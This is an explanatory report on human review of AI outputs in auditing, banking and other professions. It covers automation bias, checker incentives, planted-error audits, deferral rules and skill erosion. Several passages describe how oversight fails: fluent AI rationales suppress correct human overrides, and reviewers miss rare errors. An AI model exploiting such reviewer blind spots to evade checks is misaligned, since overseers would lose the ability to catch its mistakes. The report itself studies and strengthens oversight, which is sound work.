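In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 US crowdworkers a task close to audit work. Each person looked at ten tables from company reports and decided whether a greenhouse gas figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models make. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

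Participants made the right decision about two-thirds of the time. Rejecting every figure would have been right 57% of the time, and accepting every figure 43%.

How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Each rate is based on very few tables, but the gap is large and suggests that many people missed errors because they lacked knowledge. Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made with the table alone.

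Beck and colleagues also varied three conditions at random:

- **Extra work for disagreeing.** Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%).
- **First impressions.** The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to later decisions.
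- **A bonus.** Half the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, by finishing in the most accurate 10%. Accuracy did not improve.

The first result applies to the design of review software, which encourages approval if an analyst can approve an agent's verdict with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age or sex did. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those who were more sceptical of it caught more errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so this doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would help.

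### Teachers and harsh grades

A stricter test of automation bias shows people the same wrong answer and changes only its supposed source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such a test with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. The grade was either too harsh (four answers were correct, so it should have been 8) or too lenient (one was correct, so it should have been 2).

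The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair grade. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would be 3 points off.

| | Average gap, grade from a colleague | Average gap, grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh grade (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient grade (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh grades, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (22%) after adjusting for differences between the teachers, and by 0.20 points (about 14%) without the adjustment. For lenient grades, the label had no significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

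The gap was already 1.38 points when the grade came from a colleague. Most of the failure to correct it therefore had nothing to do with AI and would have remained if a human had marked first.

Teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI grade, but the differences between groups are uncertain. Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people interpret strictness as competence. This explanation has weaker evidence than the main result, because teachers rated the grader only after marking the exercise and, on average, rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions.

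The checklist made the errors easy to find. Real cases are more ambiguous, which could make reviewers either more deferential or more careful.

### Auditors who discounted their firm's AI system

Auditors in a similar experiment did the opposite and gave a machine's evidence less weight than a person's. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) asked them to judge a bank's allowance for loan losses. Evidence from the auditors' firm suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The evidence was otherwise identical, and both groups read that the firm approved of the source.

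The researchers also varied how the client had estimated the value of its collateral, the property securing the loans. In one version the client applied market data in fixed steps, and in the other it relied on its loan officers' judgement. The client's values were equally generous in both.

An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the results for 170 Big Four senior associates with about four years' experience on average. The table shows the average correction they proposed to the client's accounts.

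| Client's method | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Market data in fixed steps | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the client's method looked rigorous, auditors proposed a correction 43% smaller if the contrary evidence came from the AI system. The source of the evidence made no significant difference when the method was visibly subjective. Aversion to the AI system therefore reduced corrections most where the client had a persuasive case. The client's market data was also less objective than it looked, because management had used only the two most favourable of three price indices.

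Auditors in both groups agreed to about the same extent that their firm regarded the source as credible. So a firm that surveys its staff about a new tool may not find out that they give the tool's evidence less weight.

The finding that the effect depends on the client's method is fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered details of the case, and the finding was not statistically significant when those people were included. Only 4% of participants had used an AI system on an audit, so auditors who now work with such systems every day may respond differently.

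No direct replication has turned up. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, build on the result and suggest that auditors use the source of evidence as a mental shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking hard about the evidence itself. According to Gies College of Business (2025), a later study by Ulla and Commerford found that how a firm describes its system's ability to adapt affects how much people rely on the system.

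### When each failure is more likely

Reviewers are more likely to reject the machine's advice when it conflicts with something they already believe. In the audit experiment it conflicted with the client's estimate, but it can also conflict with the reviewer's own opinion. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent, although two readings of the same X-ray tend to share mistakes.

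Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it was more accurate overall than people were. In their own study, however, participants were not meaningfully more likely to reject good suggestions after seeing three bad ones.

People stay closer to a suggestion when they have less time to decide. The evidence from Beck and colleagues' experiment is less clear. After controls for other differences, people who took longer missed fewer errors but wrongly rejected more correct figures.

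Reviewers also tend to accept an AI's output when its errors are rare. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a weaker AI stayed more alert. In Dell'Acqua's model, a better algorithm can make the team perform worse if people reduce their effort enough to outweigh the gain in accuracy.

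### Why attention costs more as the machine improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this loss of effort is a rational response to how employers pay people. Knowledge at Wharton summarises their "human-AI contracting paradox" as the finding that an employer must pay more to keep somebody checking the AI properly as the AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose a careful check costs the checker $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of the machine's errors. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a reward for each output that turns out to be correct. If the machine errs with probability p, checking raises the chance of a correct output by 0.8 × p. The reward R must therefore satisfy

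R × 0.8 × p ≥ $1, or R ≥ $1.25 / p.

| Machine's errors | Correct if the checker approves everything | Correct if the checker is careful | Reward needed per correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 99% | $25 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99.8% | $125 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.98% | $1,250 |

If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a checker who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Spot checks hardly help an employer identify such a checker. An employer who re-examined 100 of that checker's outputs would find no errors about 90% of the time, compared with 98% for a careful checker.

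Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more elaborate formulas can't avoid the problem. If pay depends only on whether outputs are correct, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. With a fixed reward per correct output, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For other formulas, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so the required pay may rise much more slowly than in the table.

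The proof assumes that an employer can't fine the checker, and that the checker weighs only money against effort. An auditor who could lose a licence over a missed error, or who takes pride in the work, has another reason to be careful. Knowledge at Wharton says professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the theory assumes this without testing it. The failed bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it either, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong and the claim is about AI that rarely fails.

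An employer could also pay for confirmed catches instead of correct outputs. In the example, the checker would catch a real error about once in 1,250 outputs, so a bonus of $1,250 per catch would cost only $1 per output on average. But the checker might work for weeks without earning anything, and many people would prefer a smaller, steadier reward.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer secretly insert wrong outputs into the queue and pay the checker a bonus for each one they correct. The checker's incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the machine makes.

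If 2% of outputs contain a planted error, a bonus of $62.50 is enough, since 0.02 × 0.8 × $62.50 = $1. For 1,000 outputs, the employer pays about $1,000 in bonuses, compared with about $1.25 million under the reward for correct outputs. The checker also finds about 0.8 real errors, at a cost of nearly $1,300 per error, so the checking is worth paying for only if a missed error costs the organisation more than that.

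Planted errors also measure how well people check. If a bank plants 50 wrong closures and its analysts approve 20 of them, the bank learns that the analysts missed 40% of the planted errors. A high rate of agreement with the machine would not show this.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If an organisation planted only wrong digits, its checkers might catch 82% of them, as Beck and colleagues' participants did, but miss most errors that take knowledge of the rules to spot. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people have corrected in the past. These would be realistic, but they would include only the kinds of mistake that somebody noticed. The organisation must also remove every planted error before it affects a customer or the accounts.

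Yin and colleagues developed the method mainly for people who label data and have not tested it on auditors or investigators.

### Giving or withholding explanations

Many organisations expect written reasons to help reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Their 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a social innovation competition. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's recommendation, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The model was GPT-4, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025).

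Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. When the AI also gave rationales, evaluators followed its recommendations even more often, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. Persuasive and consistent writing appeared to drive the agreement.

A newer version of the paper explains that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice (Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Evaluators turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The 2025 version reports that AI with rationales was better than no AI, while the newer one reports an improvement only from recommendations without rationales. The benchmark is the panel's opinion, since nobody yet knows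 which ideas will succeed.

An investigation agent may create the same risk when it closes alerts. A closed alert, like a rejected idea, is usually not reviewed again, and the agent gives a fluent reason for closing it.

Explanations may reduce checking by drawing attention away from the work under review. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that nurse schedulers who received explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to check. However, they did not accept more of the AI's advice, and three participants never noticed the explanations. In another study, described in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), general users found written narratives more convincing than technical explanations in at least 90% of cases, but agreed with the AI no more often.

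An explanation can help reviewers when it reveals a reason they should reject. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, with an AI predicting who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank that wants analysts to notice bad reasons may therefore need to show explanations by default and avoid pay schemes that reward analysts for ignoring them.

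These results favour showing a reviewer the underlying records before any argument for a verdict. None of the experiments compared those two displays directly.

### Judging first and showing uncertainty

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept advice. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) lists cognitive forcing as one of four approaches to decision support.

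The legal expert in the Redgrave study judged the documents before reading the generative tool's reasoning, and changed only ten of 151 rejections to responsive after reading it. A reviewer who saw the reasoning from the start might have changed many more. We can't tell from one expert on one case whether he resisted bad advice or clung to his own mistakes. The second is a serious possibility, because Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people gave AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Judging first protects reviewers against automation bias but may strengthen algorithm aversion.

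It also removes most of the time saving. An organisation could instead hide the machine's verdict on a random 5% of cases. If analysts escalate 10% of those but only 6% of similar cases where they can see the verdict, seeing it is changing their decisions. A senior reviewer can then examine a sample to find out whether it makes those decisions better or worse.

Showing reviewers where the machine is uncertain directs their attention to the cases that need it. Suppose the machine labels 900 of 1,000 outputs as confident, with an error rate of one in 1,000, and the other 100 as uncertain, with an error rate of one in ten. A checker who concentrates on the uncertain outputs will look at 10 of the 10.9 expected errors. In the earlier example, the reward needed to motivate careful checking of these outputs is only $12.50, because errors are common among them. Bastani and Cachon similarly recommend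 an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

A drawback of confidence labels is that people check high-confidence outputs less carefully. This is sensible if the labels are accurate, but it leaves high-confidence mistakes almost unchecked. Planting errors among these outputs would show how much attention people still pay to them.

### What researchers have tested on auditors and investigators

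Research on auditors has concentrated on whether they rely on AI enough. Some of this work looks at how firms describe their systems, and *Control issues* (2024) examines how letting auditors provide input affects their reliance. Greater reliance helps only when the AI is right, so a firm that tries to increase it also needs to know how well its auditors catch the AI's errors.

The experiments on bonuses, explanations and extra work for disagreeing used participants from outside auditing and compliance, including crowdworkers, innovation evaluators and nurse schedulers. Professional training may not protect auditors from the same mistakes. Digital Health Insights reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified some fictitious patients as more sensitive to a treatment than others. Physicians failed to notice the error, even when they had evidence that the treatment did nothing, and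 they did no better than lay people in an earlier study.

A bank could run the missing test on its own analysts. It would randomly assign them to see an agent's verdicts with or without the written reasons, plant known errors in both queues and count how many each group caught. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, it would need about 80 planted errors per group, or more if a few analysts handled most of them. The bank should also count how many correct verdicts each group rejected, because analysts who rejected every verdict would catch every planted error.

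## Dividing cases between machine and expert, or having both judge each one

A bank with an investigation agent and a team of analysts can have both judge every alert, with the agent proposing a verdict and an analyst reviewing it. Or it can divide the alerts, letting the agent decide some alone and giving the rest to analysts. When both judge an alert, either might catch the other's mistakes. But in experiments, people who receive a machine's advice usually do worse than the person or the machine, whichever is better, would have done alone.

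### What over 100 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

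The researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. This puts experiments with different scoring systems on one scale. The combinations had a g of +0.64 compared with people alone and −0.23 compared with the better partner. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these figures would mean a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3 points.

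| Experiments included | g, compared with the better partner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, as an analyst does when deciding whether to close or escalate an alert. Only about 10% came from creation tasks, such as writing a text, so the apparent gain on them could be due to chance. Drafting a suspicious activity report would be a creation task.

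Whether combining people and AI helped depended most on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people sorted bird photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same researchers' experiments with fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it override good advice. If so, reviewers add least on tasks where the AI is more accurate than they are.

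Results differed greatly between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the average mostly describes that design. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average was positive (+0.22), but far too uncertain to show that dividing the work is better.

### Results with newer AI

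Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older than today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, which might have meant that the losses were disappearing.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, conducted a larger analysis of generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the gap to −0.20.

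In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This supports dividing tasks only weakly, because the experiments differed in many other ways and the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers.

People can sometimes add something to a stronger AI, which *AutoAnalysis* doesn't rule out. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed results from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 71% of the time, but together they did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved even with a model that scored only 39%, and on questions that the AI could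 not solve by itself.

The same researchers found no such benefit in data from 1,621 people who received an AI's answer and explanation but could not discuss it. Those people gained almost entirely by accepting correct answers. On every question the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people working alone. The tasks, people and AI differed between the two datasets, so the conversation may not explain all of the difference. Still, an analyst who opens a finished verdict and clicks "approve" or "reject" is in much the same position as the people who could not discuss the AI's answer. A bank that wants both the analyst and the agent to judge each alert has some reason to let analysts question the agent, though nobody has shown that this works for alerts.

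### A rule for dividing cases

Deferral avoids the problem of combining two opinions by giving each case to one decision-maker. The rule is to send a case to the person when the person's expected error plus the cost of review is below the machine's expected error. Let h be the probability that the person gets this kind of case wrong, m the probability that the machine does, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. The person should decide when

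h + c / L < m.

Dividing the cost of a review, c, by the cost of an error, L, gives the reduction in error rate at which the review breaks even. If a review costs $40 and an error costs $4,000, c / L is 1%, so the person's error rate has to be more than one percentage point lower than the machine's for the review to be worth its cost.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts in three groups.

| Group | Alerts | Machine's error (m) | Analyst's error (h) | Analyst's error plus review cost | Who decides |
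|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payments | 700 | 1% | 3% | 4% | Machine |
| Unusual business arrangements | 200 | 15% | 6% | 7% | Analyst |
| New customers with few records | 100 | 30% | 30% | 31% | Machine |

The rule produces fewer errors than either decision-maker alone and costs less:

| Design | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides all | 67 | $268,000 | $0 | $268,000 |
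| Analysts decide all | 63 | $252,000 | $40,000 | $292,000 |
| Divided by the rule | 49 | $196,000 | $8,000 | $204,000 |

The machine is least reliable on new customers, but the analysts are no better, because they have the same few records. Sending the analysts every case the machine is unsure about would cost another $4,000 and prevent no errors. The bank would do better to ask those customers for documents. For simplicity, the example treats all errors as equally serious.

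### When the rule fails

The bank doesn't know m, only the machine's stated confidence, which may be badly calibrated. Suppose the machine's stated error rate on unusual arrangements is 3%, but its true rate is 15%. The analyst's 7% now looks worse, so the bank leaves those alerts to the machine. It saves $8,000 in reviews but makes 18 more errors, and the total cost rises from $204,000 to $268,000, the same as it would have paid with no analysts.

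Too little confidence is also expensive. If the machine estimated its error rate on routine payments at 5% instead of 1%, the rule would send all 700 to analysts. The analysts would make 14 more errors than the machine, and the total cost would rise to $288,000.

The analysts' error rate is often just as uncertain. If the bank assumes they get 6% of unusual arrangements wrong but they actually get 16% wrong, the divided design costs $284,000, more than using the machine alone. An overall error rate doesn't solve this. Analysts in the example get 6.3% of all alerts wrong, and a bank that applied this figure to every group would wrongly send them the new-customer alerts.

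To estimate both rates, the bank can have analysts and the machine separately judge a random sample from each group, then compare their verdicts with the most reliable outcomes available. The sample has to include cases the machine is sure about, because those would include its overconfident errors.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues ran one of the clearest comparisons between combining AI and expert judgments and dividing cases between them. In their experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, and showing them an AI's predictions brought no benefit on average. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

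The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but made them perform worse when it was uncertain. Even where the prediction helped, the AI alone did better than a radiologist who had seen it. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with AI assistance.

The radiologists' estimates were more accurate when they had access to the patient's history, which the AI lacked. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of the radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. The radiologists failed to achieve this gain, partly because they treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. If the odds of disease start even, and a radiologist and an AI each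 raise them to 2 to 1 because of the same shadow, the correct odds are still about 2 to 1. Someone who treated the readings as independent would arrive at 4 to 1.

Agarwal and colleagues then used the data to work out who should read each X-ray for one type of finding, with each human reading costing $10. If a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If it cost far more, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases would go to both.

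This is strong evidence that assistance can waste useful information, because the participants were professionals doing familiar work. The evidence for dividing cases is less direct, since the researchers calculated how a divided system would perform but did not run one. Radiologists who knew they were receiving only the difficult X-rays might read them differently. The algorithm dates from 2019, so the right split of cases between radiologists and a current algorithm would probably be different.

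### Fact-checkers in a divided system

In their later fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues ran a system that divided cases between people and AI. Members of the public, who could look things up, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for every statement. When it was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been right only half the time. When the AI was confident, people were right less often than the AI. People and the AI were equally accurate at estimates of about 33% and 69%. The researchers therefore let the AI decide statements outside that range and gave people the ones inside it. They tested this and several other designs on new participants.

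| Design | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide all, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide all, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides all | 73.3% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than having people judge all of them with AI help or using the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimate on the statements they received added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The AI had low confidence on those statements, so its estimates gave people little useful information.

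The gain over the AI alone was small for the amount of human work. People received about 45% of the statements and raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, or one extra correct answer for every 28 statements they checked. The researchers chose the cut-offs for accuracy alone, and a rule that also counted the work of reviewing would send people fewer statements.

The researchers also calibrated the AI's estimates against a database of about 42,000 statements with known answers, an advantage that few banks have. Sorting the cases by people's own confidence instead would have worked poorly, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

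Agarwal and colleagues used the first-stage results to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from mid-2026. With web search, it classified 86.4% of statements correctly. If people made every decision after seeing its estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division would give people 13.9% of the statements and be 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone.

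Even that gain is doubtful. The researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. If that proportion is typical, faulty answers affect about 8% of the statements, far more than the 0.4 points that people are estimated to add. The estimated gain also assumes that people would respond to the new model's figures as they did to the old one's.

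Both studies favour dividing cases over having people decide all of them with AI advice. They don't show how many alerts a bank should give its analysts. The fact-checkers were amateurs with access to public sources, whereas an analyst may be able to call the customer's branch and learn something that isn't in any model's data.

### Finding out whether the partners have different information

An expert and a machine can do better together than either would alone only if at least one has useful information that the other isn't using. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a way to measure this. They estimate the best result anyone could achieve with one partner's decisions, then the best result with the other partner's information added. The difference is the most that the added information could improve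 the result.

Suppose 100 alerts all have the same machine score, and half of them are truly suspicious. Using the score alone, the bank can make at most 50 correct decisions. If analysts escalate 50 of the alerts and 40 of those are suspicious, following the analysts gives 80 correct decisions, so their verdicts can add as many as 30. If only 25 of the escalated alerts are suspicious, their verdicts add nothing to the score, even if the analysts are skilled on other cases.

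This calculation can help a bank before it designs an arrangement. If the analysts' verdicts add nothing to the machine's, neither combining their judgments nor dividing the cases between them will help with those alerts. If the verdicts add a lot but the present arrangement does no better than the machine alone, the bank is failing to use information it already pays for. The calculation requires reliable data on outcomes, which banks often lack.

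In an online experiment by Guo and colleagues, people improved more when the AI had more information that they weren't already using. Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the radiology and fact-checking studies, similarly suggested to MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that developers could train an AI to focus on what the person using it overlooks, even if it isn't the most accurate AI on its own.

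### The best model alone may not be the best helper

Organisations often choose a model by how well it does a task alone. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model that does best alone is also the best assistant. On seven realistic work tasks, each model either produced the finished work itself or wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did the work. A panel of language models compared the results without being told which model had produced them.

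On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the best work alone was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the weaker model did better without advice than with advice from any assistant, and only one assistant improved its work on average.

No people took part in the benchmark, despite its name. A person can ignore bad advice or ask what it means, and may need different help than a weak model does. The results are therefore a reason to test an assistant with the analysts who will use it, but they don't show which model to give those analysts.

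### Dividing the tasks within a case

An organisation can also divide the work within each case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) bases the division on how an accountant would check the result. A model can do most of the work if the accountant can check the result by tracing a source or repeating a calculation. If accepting the result means choosing between defensible assumptions, the accountant leads and the model looks for weaknesses.

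For a bank's loan losses, a model could extract the balances and calculate the allowance under scenarios that the accountants have approved. The accountants would choose the weight of each scenario. Huang and colleagues call these divisions of work untested hypotheses. Even sorting the tasks is difficult. Two people who independently classified 20 invented cases agreed on a single type of work in only 12.

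Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested a division of this kind with 71 people who audited generative AI by trying to provoke a shopping assistant into giving harmful or misleading answers. The researchers automated some tasks with AI, had it assist with others, and reserved certain decisions for people. AI agents suggested what to try, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, while the auditors decided what counted as a failure and what to submit.

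With this help, the auditors explored a wider range of problems and found more of them. They also relied more on the AI's assessments and often submitted its draft reports with few changes. Reserving a decision for a person therefore did not ensure that the person made it independently. The study compared the full set of AI tools with no AI, so it can't show whether the auditors would have kept the benefit if the AI had only suggested what to try and left the assessments and reports to them.

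## How experts keep and learn their skills

A reviewer has to know how to do the work to catch a machine's mistakes. Most of today's auditors and analysts learned by doing routine tasks, such as testing invoices or closing harmless alerts, which taught them what ordinary records look like. Software now does many of these tasks. ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* gives sending confirmation letters and preparing data for senior colleagues to examine as examples of trainee work that AI is changing. Staut (2026), in *Where Do Your First-Years Get Their Reps Now?*, urges firms not to remove such tasks until they have asked what the tasks provided besides the finished work.

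Senior staff already have the skills but can lose them without practice. Researchers call this deskilling or skill erosion. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automated systems relied on supervisors who had once done the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies the warning to computer-security staff.

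### An accounting firm that forgot how to do the work

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe, under the pseudonym AccComp, an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, the things a company uses for years, such as machinery and buildings.

A company spreads the cost of a long-term asset such as a machine over several years, but it may spread it differently in its accounts and its tax return. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. If the company deducts €10,000 a year in its accounts and 25% of the remaining value each year in its tax return, the total deductions differ by €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two. Accountants have to keep track of these differences, and they learn to do so mostly from experience because the official rules in AccComp's country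 give little practical guidance.

In 2008 AccComp introduced a program that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports. It worked very well. The tax office had fewer questions, and the accountants had more time for other work. Over the next seven years, they gave up three habits that had maintained their skill:

- They stopped following how the program reached its figures. It could display the logic behind them, but the accountants rarely looked.
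- They stopped keeping up with tax law, because the supplier updated the program whenever the law changed. One accountant attended outside courses and taught the others, but a colleague recalled often tuning out during the internal sessions.
- They stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office asked about an unclear item, one accountant simply copied the program's suggested answer.

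Managers had no reason to intervene while the reports were correct. They encouraged most staff to attend outside training but didn't require it, and nobody tested the accountants' knowledge. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which relying on the program made people complacent, so they paid less attention and lost skill. Doing the task by hand then became harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the program.

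In 2015 AccComp moved to a single accounting system that had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and the colleague who had taught the others soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. The accountants hadn't recorded the differences between accounting and tax deductions because they hadn't realised that the old program had done this for them. AccComp had to call in the program's supplier to correct the reports.

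The staff relearned the work by studying old client files, the program's manual and the tax rules. AccComp held workshops on example cases, made training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost skills themselves. Nobody measured those skills before or after. Two of the four had joined the department around the time the program arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the task. The trouble began when AccComp withdrew a program that worked, so the case doesn't directly show that people miss a program's errors. But the accountants had stopped checking the program's reports, so an error would probably have reached the tax office.

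### Skill loss in other professions

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses the best-known measurement of how using AI affects experts' skills, a study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. This drop may reflect lost skill, but the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

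People who learn with AI from the start may never learn to do the work themselves. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, especially if they used the help passively. They were not significantly more efficient. In a larger trial, almost 1,000 consultants did data-science tasks better with AI, but that doesn't show that they learned to do the tasks alone.

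### How accountants use the machine's confidence

Accountants with more experience seem better at deciding when to trust AI. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used one supplier's accounting software. The software suggests a category for each transaction, such as travel or office supplies, and gives a confidence score.

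| Measure | Accountants using AI, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Share of time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower |
| Different accounts used in the ledger | 12% more |
| Time needed to close a month's books | 7.5 days less |

Spending less time on data entry saves about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) puts the time needed to close the books at about 14 days with AI, compared with almost 22 without it.

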